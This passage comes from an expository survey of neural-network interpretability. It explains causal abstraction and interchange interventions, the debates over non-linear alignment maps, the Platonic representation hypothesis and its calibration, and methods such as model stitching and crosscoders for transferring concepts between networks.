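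The idea comes from general research on causal models. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues defined when two causal models with different levels of detail are consistent descriptions of the same system. Beckers and Halpern developed this in 2019 into constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and a leftover group can hold the low-level variables that correspond to no high-level variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026). In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned this into a way to test neural networks. The 2023 theory extends it to concepts that share units, and includes steering and ablation as special cases.

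### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention tests a proposed match by running the network on two inputs, a base and a source. While the network processes the base, the researcher replaces part of its activity with the corresponding activity from the source, then lets the network finish. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, using (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source.

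In the adding network above, the base gives hidden values of (3, 3, 1) and the source gives (9, 6, 4). Putting the source's first value into the base run gives (9, 3, 1) and changes the output from 6 to 12. If the first unit holds a + b, the algorithm also predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Swapping the second value instead gives an output of 9, so the second unit can't hold a + b.

One successful swap isn't enough to show that the first unit holds a + b. Each number in this source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. The result would also be 12 if the unit held b + c or a + c. A source that changes the three numbers by different amounts can distinguish the three hypotheses.

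| Source | Output after swapping the first unit | Prediction if it holds a + b | Prediction if it holds b + c | Prediction if it holds a + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 0, 9) | 7 | 7 | 10 | 15 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice, the score covers only the swaps researchers have tried.

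The choice of pairs also affects the score. If the algorithm predicts that half of the swaps will leave the answer unchanged, swapping a unit that does nothing would score 50%. To avoid crediting such units, Geiger and colleagues focused on swaps that should change the answer. They also looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap worked in both directions. For each candidate location, they ran a million swaps among 1,000 sentence pairs. BERT, which got 88% of the test questions right, matched almost every step of a logical algorithm on a substantial set of examples. The sets were much smaller for a simpler network that got only 46% right.

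### Learning which direction to swap

A concept may be spread over several units, as the rotated network in the first section showed. If we apply the same rotation to the adding network's two useful units, and write S for a + b, they become

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c, h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c,

and the output weights become −0.2 and 1.4. The base now gives (−0.6, 4.2) and the source gives (0.6, 10.8). The outputs are still 6 and 15, but swapping the first unit gives 5.76 and swapping the second gives 15.24, so neither swap produces the 12 that the algorithm predicts.

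The researcher has to swap along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which holds S. For any direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + v(v·h_source − v·h_base).

Here v·h is 9 for the source and 3 for the base, so the swap adds 6v. The hidden values become (3, 9) and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues start with an algorithm and a guess about which layer holds its variables. They rotate the layer's activations, swap some of the rotated coordinates between inputs, rotate back and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network's weights. The researcher chooses in advance how many coordinates to give each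 variable. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, learns that number too.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a version of BERT that had learned to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the entailment, so not playing sitars doesn't entail not playing instruments. Their algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. In BERT's ninth layer, DAS found 256 directions for each variable and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. When the researchers replaced these directions with the closest set of individual units, accuracy fell to 51%.

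The 100% score is the best of three runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured it on the same data they used to train the rotation. In a second experiment, they split the "entailment" directions into one part for each word's identity, and swapping these parts separately was up to 98% accurate. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side and had not yet computed whether one entailed the other, so a researcher who relied on the first score alone would have mislabeled the directions.

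A smaller network gave a different result. It had learned to compare two pairs of objects and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. DAS again reached 100%, but this time the researchers couldn't recover an object's identity from the directions for "these two are the same". Swaps that tried to were 51% accurate, about chance, so this network had computed the relation itself.

### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

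DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. An alignment map, the function that converts activations into variables for swapping, could be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on this function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions.

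First, the possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Second, no two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, so that no information about the input is lost. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, this almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the usual architecture for language models. Third, for each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activations that leads to it. Fourth, the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Fifth, the network must solve the task.

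Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a unique pattern of activations. After a swap, the combined variables can identify both the base and the source. A sufficiently flexible map can convert each combination into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map contains a lookup table. It could make a network that adds b + c first look like one that adds a + b first, because it supplies the algorithm's answer for every swap.

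The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments show that a flexible map can succeed even when the network doesn't. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia language models, using a second neural network as the alignment map.

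Before training, when the models' weights were still random, the match was already perfect for models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the map could still align them with the algorithm. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. By contrast, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

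This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex enough probe can learn a task by itself. They never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

One answer is to keep the map linear. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard find this plausible because later parts of a system can easily read information stored linearly. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model held a causal variable in a non-linear form. The circles for days of the week have two dimensions but still lie in a linear subspace. The small recurrent networks that stored positions by the size of their activations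 are an exception. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps in the Pythia experiment but admit they can't formally justify this. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves.

Another way to tell is to test the map on new kinds of input. In the main experiments, the same names could appear in the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low. A map that works only for familiar names has probably learned facts about those names, and a researcher could detect this without first deciding whether representations are linear. But passing such a test doesn't prove that the network uses the algorithm, because a false match might also work on new inputs.

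### Misleading swaps with linear maps

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how. Suppose one unit is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but has no effect on the output. A second unit is 0 for every real input, but would change the answer if it became active. The base input gives (−1, 0) and the source input gives (1, 0). Replacing either unit's base value with its source value doesn't change the answer. But replacing the base's component along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71) with the source's gives (0, 1). This activates the second unit and changes the answer, which makes it look as if the network uses the concept.

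Makelov and colleagues considered such a swap misleading because it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that this alone doesn't make a swap misleading. In the original adding network, for example, swapping the first unit changes the two useful units from (3, 3) to (9, 3). That change, (6, 0), is the sum of (3, 3) and (3, −3). The second part raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the output. A genuine swap can therefore move the activations partly along a direction that doesn't affect the output. Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers, so the dispute wasn't simply between supporters and critics of causal abstraction.

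*Parasite Features* describes a broader version of the problem, in which both directions may be active in ordinary use. One direction distinguishes the inputs, and an unrelated one controls the output. An alignment map can combine them into a "parasite feature" that passes the swap test. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a feature if the inputs form tight, well-separated groups and the gap to the other output is large enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

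To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that English doesn't have, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". There is no reason to expect a competent language model to follow this rule, but they found a map for Pythia-1b under which swapping a masculine subject for a feminine one made plural verbs much more likely. Their map was only slightly more flexible than the one in DAS, because it added a linear transformation of two coordinates after the rotation.

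Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation of a real model, so the second example is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, and a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that it has a variable for carrying the one. To test this, a researcher can run the model on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and replace the carry variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the test.

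Sutter and colleagues then moved the activations to many points in the plane that the map had found, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry lay apart from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. For comparison, they did the same with a concept that a model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the addition task, however, the unaltered sums all lay in a region where the answer didn't change.

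Ablation supported the same conclusion. Removing the two directions reduced Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The 0.3-point drop is larger than the usual variation between random pairs (0.13 points), but far too small if the model needs the two directions whenever it carries. Since models can compensate for missing components, Sutter and colleagues treat this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the directions play no part in the calculation.

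One possible safeguard is to limit how much a map can magnify a signal, because the linear map in the proof stretches the difference between inputs until it crosses the boundary between outputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a limit in its definition of a representation. But a stricter map may miss real concepts. Llama might still have a variable for the carry, stored in a non-linear form that could not be found with any of these maps.

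## Do separately trained networks form the same concepts?

The methods so far map concepts onto one network at a time. If separately trained networks form the same concepts, much of that work would carry over to other networks, and there would be more reason to expect machine concepts to resemble ours. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the best-known case for shared concepts, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, even if their training goals and kinds of data differ.

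The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows that real things cast on a wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene. Networks that model the scene behind their data should end up with similar representations, whether they learn from photographs or captions.

### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks represented images in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. Vision and language models are harder to compare because they take different inputs, so the researchers used captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then checked whether the two models treated the same items as similar.

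Language models that predicted text better had internal representations more similar to those of the vision models, even though they had learned only from text. The similarity was highest with CLIP, a vision model that learns from images paired with text, and fell after CLIP was trained further to sort images into fixed categories. Language models whose representations were more similar to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

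Huh and colleagues' main explanation is that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Many representations can separate cats from cars, but few of them also help to count cats, name breeds and predict what a cat will do next. Size may matter too, because two large networks are more likely to be able to reach the same best solution, while two small ones may end up with different approximations. Deep networks also tend to learn simple solutions rather than complicated ones that fit equally well, which further narrows the range of likely solutions.

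These arguments apply best to networks that have similar tasks and information. Huh and colleagues point out that touch conveys shape but not colour, so a network that learned from touch could not fully converge with one that learned from photographs.

### Two ways to score agreement

Like RSA, the usual scores compare relations between items. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the activations themselves. Let X be the matrix of one network's activations, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and Y the matrix for the other network. After subtracting each column's average,

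CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either set of activations doesn't change it. If each network has only one unit, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between them.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores how far apart items are and uses only the lists of closest items. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in two networks, and there are n items, then

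overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Suppose three networks each have one unit and respond to five items as follows. The nearest neighbour of each item is in brackets.

| Item | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 (wolf) | 0 (fox) | 0 (wolf) |
| wolf | 1 (dog) | 3 (fox) | 1 (dog) |
| fox | 3 (wolf) | 1 (dog) | 20 (wolf) |
| car | 10 (van) | 10 (van) | −4 (van) |
| van | 12 (car) | 12 (car) | −6 (car) |

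With k = 1, networks A and B have the same nearest neighbour only for the car and the van, so their overlap is 2/5. A and C have the same nearest neighbour for all five items, so their overlap is 1. By contrast, CKA is higher for A and B (0.93) than for A and C (0.23). A and B score high because both put a wide gap between animals and vehicles, and this gap dominates CKA even though they differ in which animals they place closest together. A and C score low because C places the fox far from everything else.

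### Removing chance similarity

Both scores can be above zero for networks that have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that for CKA, this chance similarity grows with network width. They considered two layers of unrelated random numbers, with d₁ and d₂ units, each with variance 1. On n items, the squared covariances between the layers add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average. If both layers have d units, their CKA is about d/(n + d). On 1,024 items, this is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.89 for layers of 8,192.

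The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is just under 1%.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. Larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with size even if they weren't converging.

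To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one network, so that each image is compared with a random caption, and recompute the score. They repeat this many times and set a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 ),

where s is the real score and s_max the highest possible one. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.89 becomes only 0.09. When the reported score is the best match among many layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and pick the best match again each time. The threshold then reflects the search as well.

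Gröger and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

| Score | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall geometry | 0.89 | 0.39 |
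| Neighbour overlap | closest items | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, neighbour overlap rose systematically with model size, but CKA no longer did. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern, although only the two larger video models had a clear rise in neighbour overlap.

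Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The main evidence for the original hypothesis still stands, because Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap and had noted that CKA showed only a very weak trend. But calibration removes the reason to think that the agreement extends to the whole space. Two networks may both place "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "fox", yet differ in how much further away they place "car".

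### Agreement before and after training

Two networks that beat the shuffled scores agree by more than chance, but they may not have learned what they agree on. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether such agreement comes from training, using 14 language models and 800 questions on science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights were still random.

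| Models | Average CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The untrained models agreed more on both scores. With five neighbours and 800 questions, chance overlap is only 0.6%, so luck can't explain this. More likely, even random weights preserve some of the structure in a text, so networks of similar design that receive the same questions will agree to some extent before they have learned anything. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts without a comparison to untrained models.

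Usama and Chang also conclude that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and shared data, and isn't evidence of a common model of reality. The scores don't establish that, because they don't show in what ways the networks are similar. Untrained networks might group questions by length and wording, and trained ones by subject. The trained networks would then have learned their similarity, even if its total score was lower than before training. The result also doesn't contradict the trend that Huh and colleagues found by comparing stronger trained models with weaker ones. An untrained vision model should also have much less in common with an untrained language model than two untrained language models have with each other, since a photograph doesn't look like its caption.

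The same study found that the trained models' representations were more alike on questions that most of the models got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Neighbour overlap showed the same difference. The models spread their attention more evenly over the text of hard questions, and Usama and Chang suggest that this causes the greater similarity, though their evidence is a correlation. In mathematics, the representations were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang attribute this to arithmetic allowing few correct methods, so that models that succeed must work in similar ways.

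These CKA scores aren't calibrated. The models typically have thousands of units per layer, and each group contained only about 200 questions, so much of the score could be chance similarity. Comparing the groups is safer than relying on the scores themselves, because the groups were similar in size.

Usama and Chang also divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that the models process a question in similar ways but compute their answers differently. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274.

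Finally, they trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, and applied it to another. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions it relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the questions tested, so the models make little use of this shared information. But whether an answer will be correct is an unusual thing to probe for, and the result is weak evidence about whether models use shared concepts such as "dog" or "French".

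### Networks that predict what happens next

A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. Predicting these changes is closer to modelling reality than labelling photographs is, so world models test the hypothesis more directly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such networks on five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope. Each network consisted of an existing vision model, which stayed fixed, and a predictor that learned to forecast the vision model's next output. The predictors had the same design, but the vision models had been trained in different ways.

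The researchers used the predictor with the best overall planning results as a reference and measured other predictors' neighbour overlap with it during training. Predictors attached to two quite different vision models, SigLIP and MAE, grew more like the reference in most tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that learning to predict created some of this agreement, rather than all of it being passed on from the vision models, which were already somewhat alike. Their evidence is that overlap was usually lower in the predictors after one round of training than in the vision models, and then often rose by the tenth round. In several cases the predictors also became less like their own vision models over the same period.

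A predictor attached to ResNet, an older kind of vision network, didn't converge with the others. Its weakness might explain this, since it planned poorly in most of the tasks and Huh and colleagues found that weak models differ. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more than one of the predictors that did resemble the reference (72%). That result favours Li and colleagues' view that architecture limits convergence.

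In two of the tasks, joining the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another often still produced successful plans. But overlap sometimes fell or levelled off with longer training. The study covers only simulated tasks, and each comparison is between networks that learned about the same small environment.

### A shared list of attributes

Networks could agree on neighbours but not on distances if they recognise the same attributes and give them different weights. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) develop this idea in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, and write a network's activation for an input X as

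f(X) = A( Z(X) ⊙ M(X) ) + η.

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes X has, and it is the same for every network. M(X) lists how strongly this network expresses each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the network's directions for the attributes, and η is noise.

Suppose a dog is an animal, furry, four-legged and tame, and a wolf is the same except that it is wild. Assume the attributes' directions are perpendicular and every activation has length 1. In a network that expresses all attributes equally, the dot product of dog and wolf is 3/4, or 0.75. In one that expresses "tame" and "wild" twice as strongly as the rest, it is 3/7, or 0.43. A car with none of these attributes has a dot product of 0 with the dog in both networks. In both, the wolf is therefore closer to the dog than the car is, but the distance between dog and wolf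 differs. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that if the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, an item's close neighbours are roughly the items that share more than a certain number of attributes with it.

The theory was tested on 24 vision, language and mixed models. Replacing the activations with sparse autoencoder features, which should be closer to a list of attributes, raised neighbour overlap for most pairs of models, especially when one worked with images and the other with text. The theory also implies that models agree more about common words, because the models have more examples of those words to learn from. Noise normally shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a word four times as common should be half as noisy. Agreement between text models followed this pattern, even among words of a single part of speech.

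The tests support the theory but don't establish that one true list of attributes exists. Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn quite different features, so these autoencoders can't reliably recover Z. The models tested also had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

Huh and colleagues had suggested that what networks share is a record of how often things occur together. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information,

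PMI(x, y) = log[ P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ].

If cats and sofas each appear in 1% of scenes, and appear together in 0.5%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 50, or about 3.9. Some networks learn by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, and in ideal conditions the dot product of two items' representations equals the items' PMI plus a constant. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that this explains convergence in general. Different datasets have different co-occurrences, and representations with a few thousand dimensions may not be able to capture the PMIs among billions of items. It is also unclear how the result applies to ordinary language models.

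### What the "perfect" proof covers

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem in which agreement is complete. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, announced in its summary of the work that the hypothesis is now "a theorem". The theorem applies to a much narrower class of networks than the hypothesis does. An embedded deep linear network computes

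f(x) = M_O W_D … W₁ M_I x,

where training adjusts the weights W₁ to W_D, and M_O and M_I are fixed, invertible matrices that stand in for the surrounding layers. The network has no nonlinear functions, so however deep it is, its output is a linear function of its input.

Many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and most of them give different representations. In the smallest case, a network with two weights has to learn y = 4x, so any pair with w₁w₂ = 4 will do. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, updates the weights after small random batches of examples. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty for large updates. If the labels are noisy, an error r remains even at the best solution, and the penalty is proportional to

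r²x²(w₁² + w₂²).

The weights 1 and 4 have the same product as 2 and 2, but their squares sum to 17 rather than 8, so a penalty on the sum of squares makes training favour the balanced pair. In a larger network, one layer could likewise stretch some directions and the next layer undo the stretching. The penalty removes this freedom too, leaving only rotations and changes of scale.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer of one such network then perfectly matches every layer of the other, even if the two differ in width and depth. Both networks must reach the lowest possible value of the penalised objective and learn the same linear targets. The inputs of one must also be an invertible linear transformation of the inputs of the other, and no such transformation turns photographs into captions. The result fails if the remaining error depends on the input, as it generally would with more complicated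 targets. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, also proves that it fails under weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training.

Bangachev and colleagues object that a network whose layers all hold the same representation is really a single-layer network, so the theorem leaves out what depth contributes. The theorem still shows that the randomness of training can select one representation from countless others that fit equally well. None of Huh and colleagues' three explanations includes this effect, and it is still unknown whether it matters much in nonlinear networks.

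### What are the networks agreeing about?

Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't show that they represent dogs. Landau and Keren (2026) argue this in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. If the pattern represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in bad light", and the animal has made no mistake about the horse. If two networks both respond this way, their similarity tables can match perfectly without settling whether their patterns mean "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light".

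Landau and Keren see support for their argument in the finding that much of the apparent convergence was chance similarity. Calibration can remove chance similarity, but the doubt about meaning is a separate problem that would remain even if the calibrated score were 1.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar structures but rejects the Platonic account of this similarity. It argues that representations can't converge on reality because reality isn't a representation. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues say that networks converge on a representation of the events that generate their data. Landau and Keren also allow this modest reading, in which the Platonic hypothesis is about shared statistics and doesn't require a theory of meaning.

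The statistics may still be those of human records rather than of the world in general, because people chose what to photograph and write about. Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that models trained on completely unrelated data don't agree. This possible dependence on human records is a smaller problem for finding human concepts in networks than for the Platonic hypothesis. Networks that learn from human records are more likely to form human-like concepts, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that a very different mind would form them too.

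The best reply to Fodor's problem is that a pattern's meaning depends on what the system uses it for as well as what causes it. Ruth Millikan and others argue that the "dog" pattern represents dogs because responding to dogs made it useful in evolution, so a response to a horse is an error. Networks didn't evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning from feedback can also give an internal state a function. If he is right, a network's pattern could represent dogs because of how it contributed to correct answers during training. Two networks would share the concept if their patterns had the same function. Similarity scores can't show this, but interventions on each network might.

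## Can concepts found in one network be carried over to another?

Even if two networks form similar concepts, researchers can't directly apply the feature labels from one to the other. For each new language model, they usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on every layer they want to study, label its thousands of features and check the labels. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atlas-Alignment* that this typically means processing billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and can't keep pace with the release of new models. A map between networks would let researchers label one model carefully and reuse the labels for others.

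### Translating activations and matching features

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two things that such a map might achieve. Suppose networks A and B each have an SAE, with an encoder E that turns activations x into feature strengths and a decoder D that turns the strengths back into activations. Translation succeeds if B's decoder can rebuild B's activations from A's feature strengths for the same input:

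D_B( E_A(x_A) ) = x_B.

Concept consistency requires the feature strengths themselves to agree:

E_A(x_A) = E_B(x_B).

Only concept consistency allows a researcher to copy the label of feature 12 in A to feature 12 in B. If the strengths agree and B's SAE reconstructs perfectly, translation also succeeds, but translation can succeed without concept consistency. Suppose each dictionary contains two features that both point along the network's direction for dogs. A's encoder uses the first and B's uses the second, so a dog produces strengths of (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. B's decoder gives the right activation for either list, so translation is perfect. But a researcher who copies the label "dog" from A's first feature to B's first feature has labelled a feature that B's encoder never uses for dogs.

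A map between two networks can match their values for each item, or only the overall distribution of values. Suppose networks A and B each have one unit, which gives 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and half the pictures show dogs. The map x → −x from A to B turns every dog into a cat, yet half the translated values are still 1 and half are −1, as in B. Applying the map twice restores the original values, so a round trip doesn't reveal the mistake either. Comparing the translated value with B's own value for a single picture would reveal it.

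### Stitching networks together

Many methods for relating two networks learn from pairs of activations, one from each network, for the same input. Pairs are easy to get for two language models, which can read the same text, but scarcer when one network takes images and the other takes captions. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of model stitching in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) developed it into a general way to compare networks. A researcher runs the early layers of one network, A, passes the activations through a small trainable map and feeds the result into the later layers of another, B. The map is kept simple so that it aligns the two representations without doing much of the task itself. Researchers can train it on paired activations or only on the combined network's answers. The stitching penalty is the combined network's extra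 error compared with B alone.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched smaller and larger language models from the same family. They used maps of the form

h_B ≈ h_A P + b,

and trained one in each direction to reproduce the other model's activations. The table gives the error in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

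| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Starts in smaller, ends in larger | Starts in larger, ends in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The best result, from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, only equals what the smaller model achieves alone. Every other combination does worse than both of its models do alone.

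The same maps also carry individual concepts, because a direction d in the smaller model becomes dP in the larger one. A probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Directions that make Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. A transferred SAE was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because a linear map from a space with fewer dimensions can reach only part of a larger space. With further training, however, it reached high reconstruction quality with 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch.

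A low stitching penalty doesn't always mean the representations match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy from small image networks even when they fed a late layer of one into a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that the map produced different activations that happened to lead to similar answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training a stitch on outputs alone is too loose, while requiring the activations to match is too strict, because it penalises differences that later layers ignore. Chen and colleagues used the strict method, so Hernandez and colleagues' objection applies less to their results.

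### Dictionaries shared between networks

Researchers can train a dictionary on several networks at once instead of mapping a finished one onto another network. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, has an encoder for each network and adds the encoders' outputs into one list of feature strengths. A decoder for each network then rebuilds that network's activations from the list. A universal SAE, which Thasarathan and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the lists separate and trains each network's list to rebuild the other networks' activations. Both methods learn from paired activations.

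Dhimoila and colleagues compared these methods on three image models with a benchmark called InterVenchA. In one test, they trained a probe on a few of network A's features, then applied its weights to the same-numbered features in B. In others, they found features in A whose removal made certain kinds of image unrecognisable, then removed the corresponding features in B. Tests on the dictionaries' directions contribute to a translation score, and those on the feature strengths make up a concept score.

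| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.14 | 0 |
| Crosscoder, given both networks' activations | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder, given one network's activations | 0.32 | 0 |
| Universal SAE | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Coupled SAE, with 1% of the data paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The crosscoder adds its encoders' outputs together, which gives both networks the same list by construction. Its concept score therefore depends on having both networks' activations, and each encoder alone produces a poor list. The universal SAE translates well, but its features often don't match. Dhimoila and colleagues suggest that it can get stuck with duplicate features, as in the dog example. Their own method, the coupled SAE, trains for translation and concept consistency together.

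Training for translation didn't reliably produce concept consistency, or the reverse. Item-by-item training for translation alone scored 0.73 on translation and 0.22 on consistency, while training for consistency alone scored 0.14 and 0.60. But in a synthetic test with known factors, training for translation also matched 97.5% of the shared factors. Dictionary size may explain the difference. The synthetic dictionaries had fewer features than the representation had axes, which leaves little room for duplicates, while the image models' dictionaries had eight times as many features as axes.

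Without any paired images, training for both properties in distribution did no better than training separate SAEs. Pairing 1% of the images (about 12,000) worked as well as or better than pairing all of them. With 0.1% paired, the scores fell to 0.60 and 0.54.

Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, made 2,063 choices to test the benchmark against human judgement. For each choice, they saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one network, then picked the more similar of two sets of images from another network. One set came from the feature with the same number and the other from a random feature. The volunteers chose the matching set 52% of the time for separate SAEs, 59% for features that had failed the benchmark's transfer test and 67% for features that had passed it. The benchmark therefore reflects something people can see, but the volunteers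 missed a third of the matches it rated as good.

### Coordinates from a few hundred anchors

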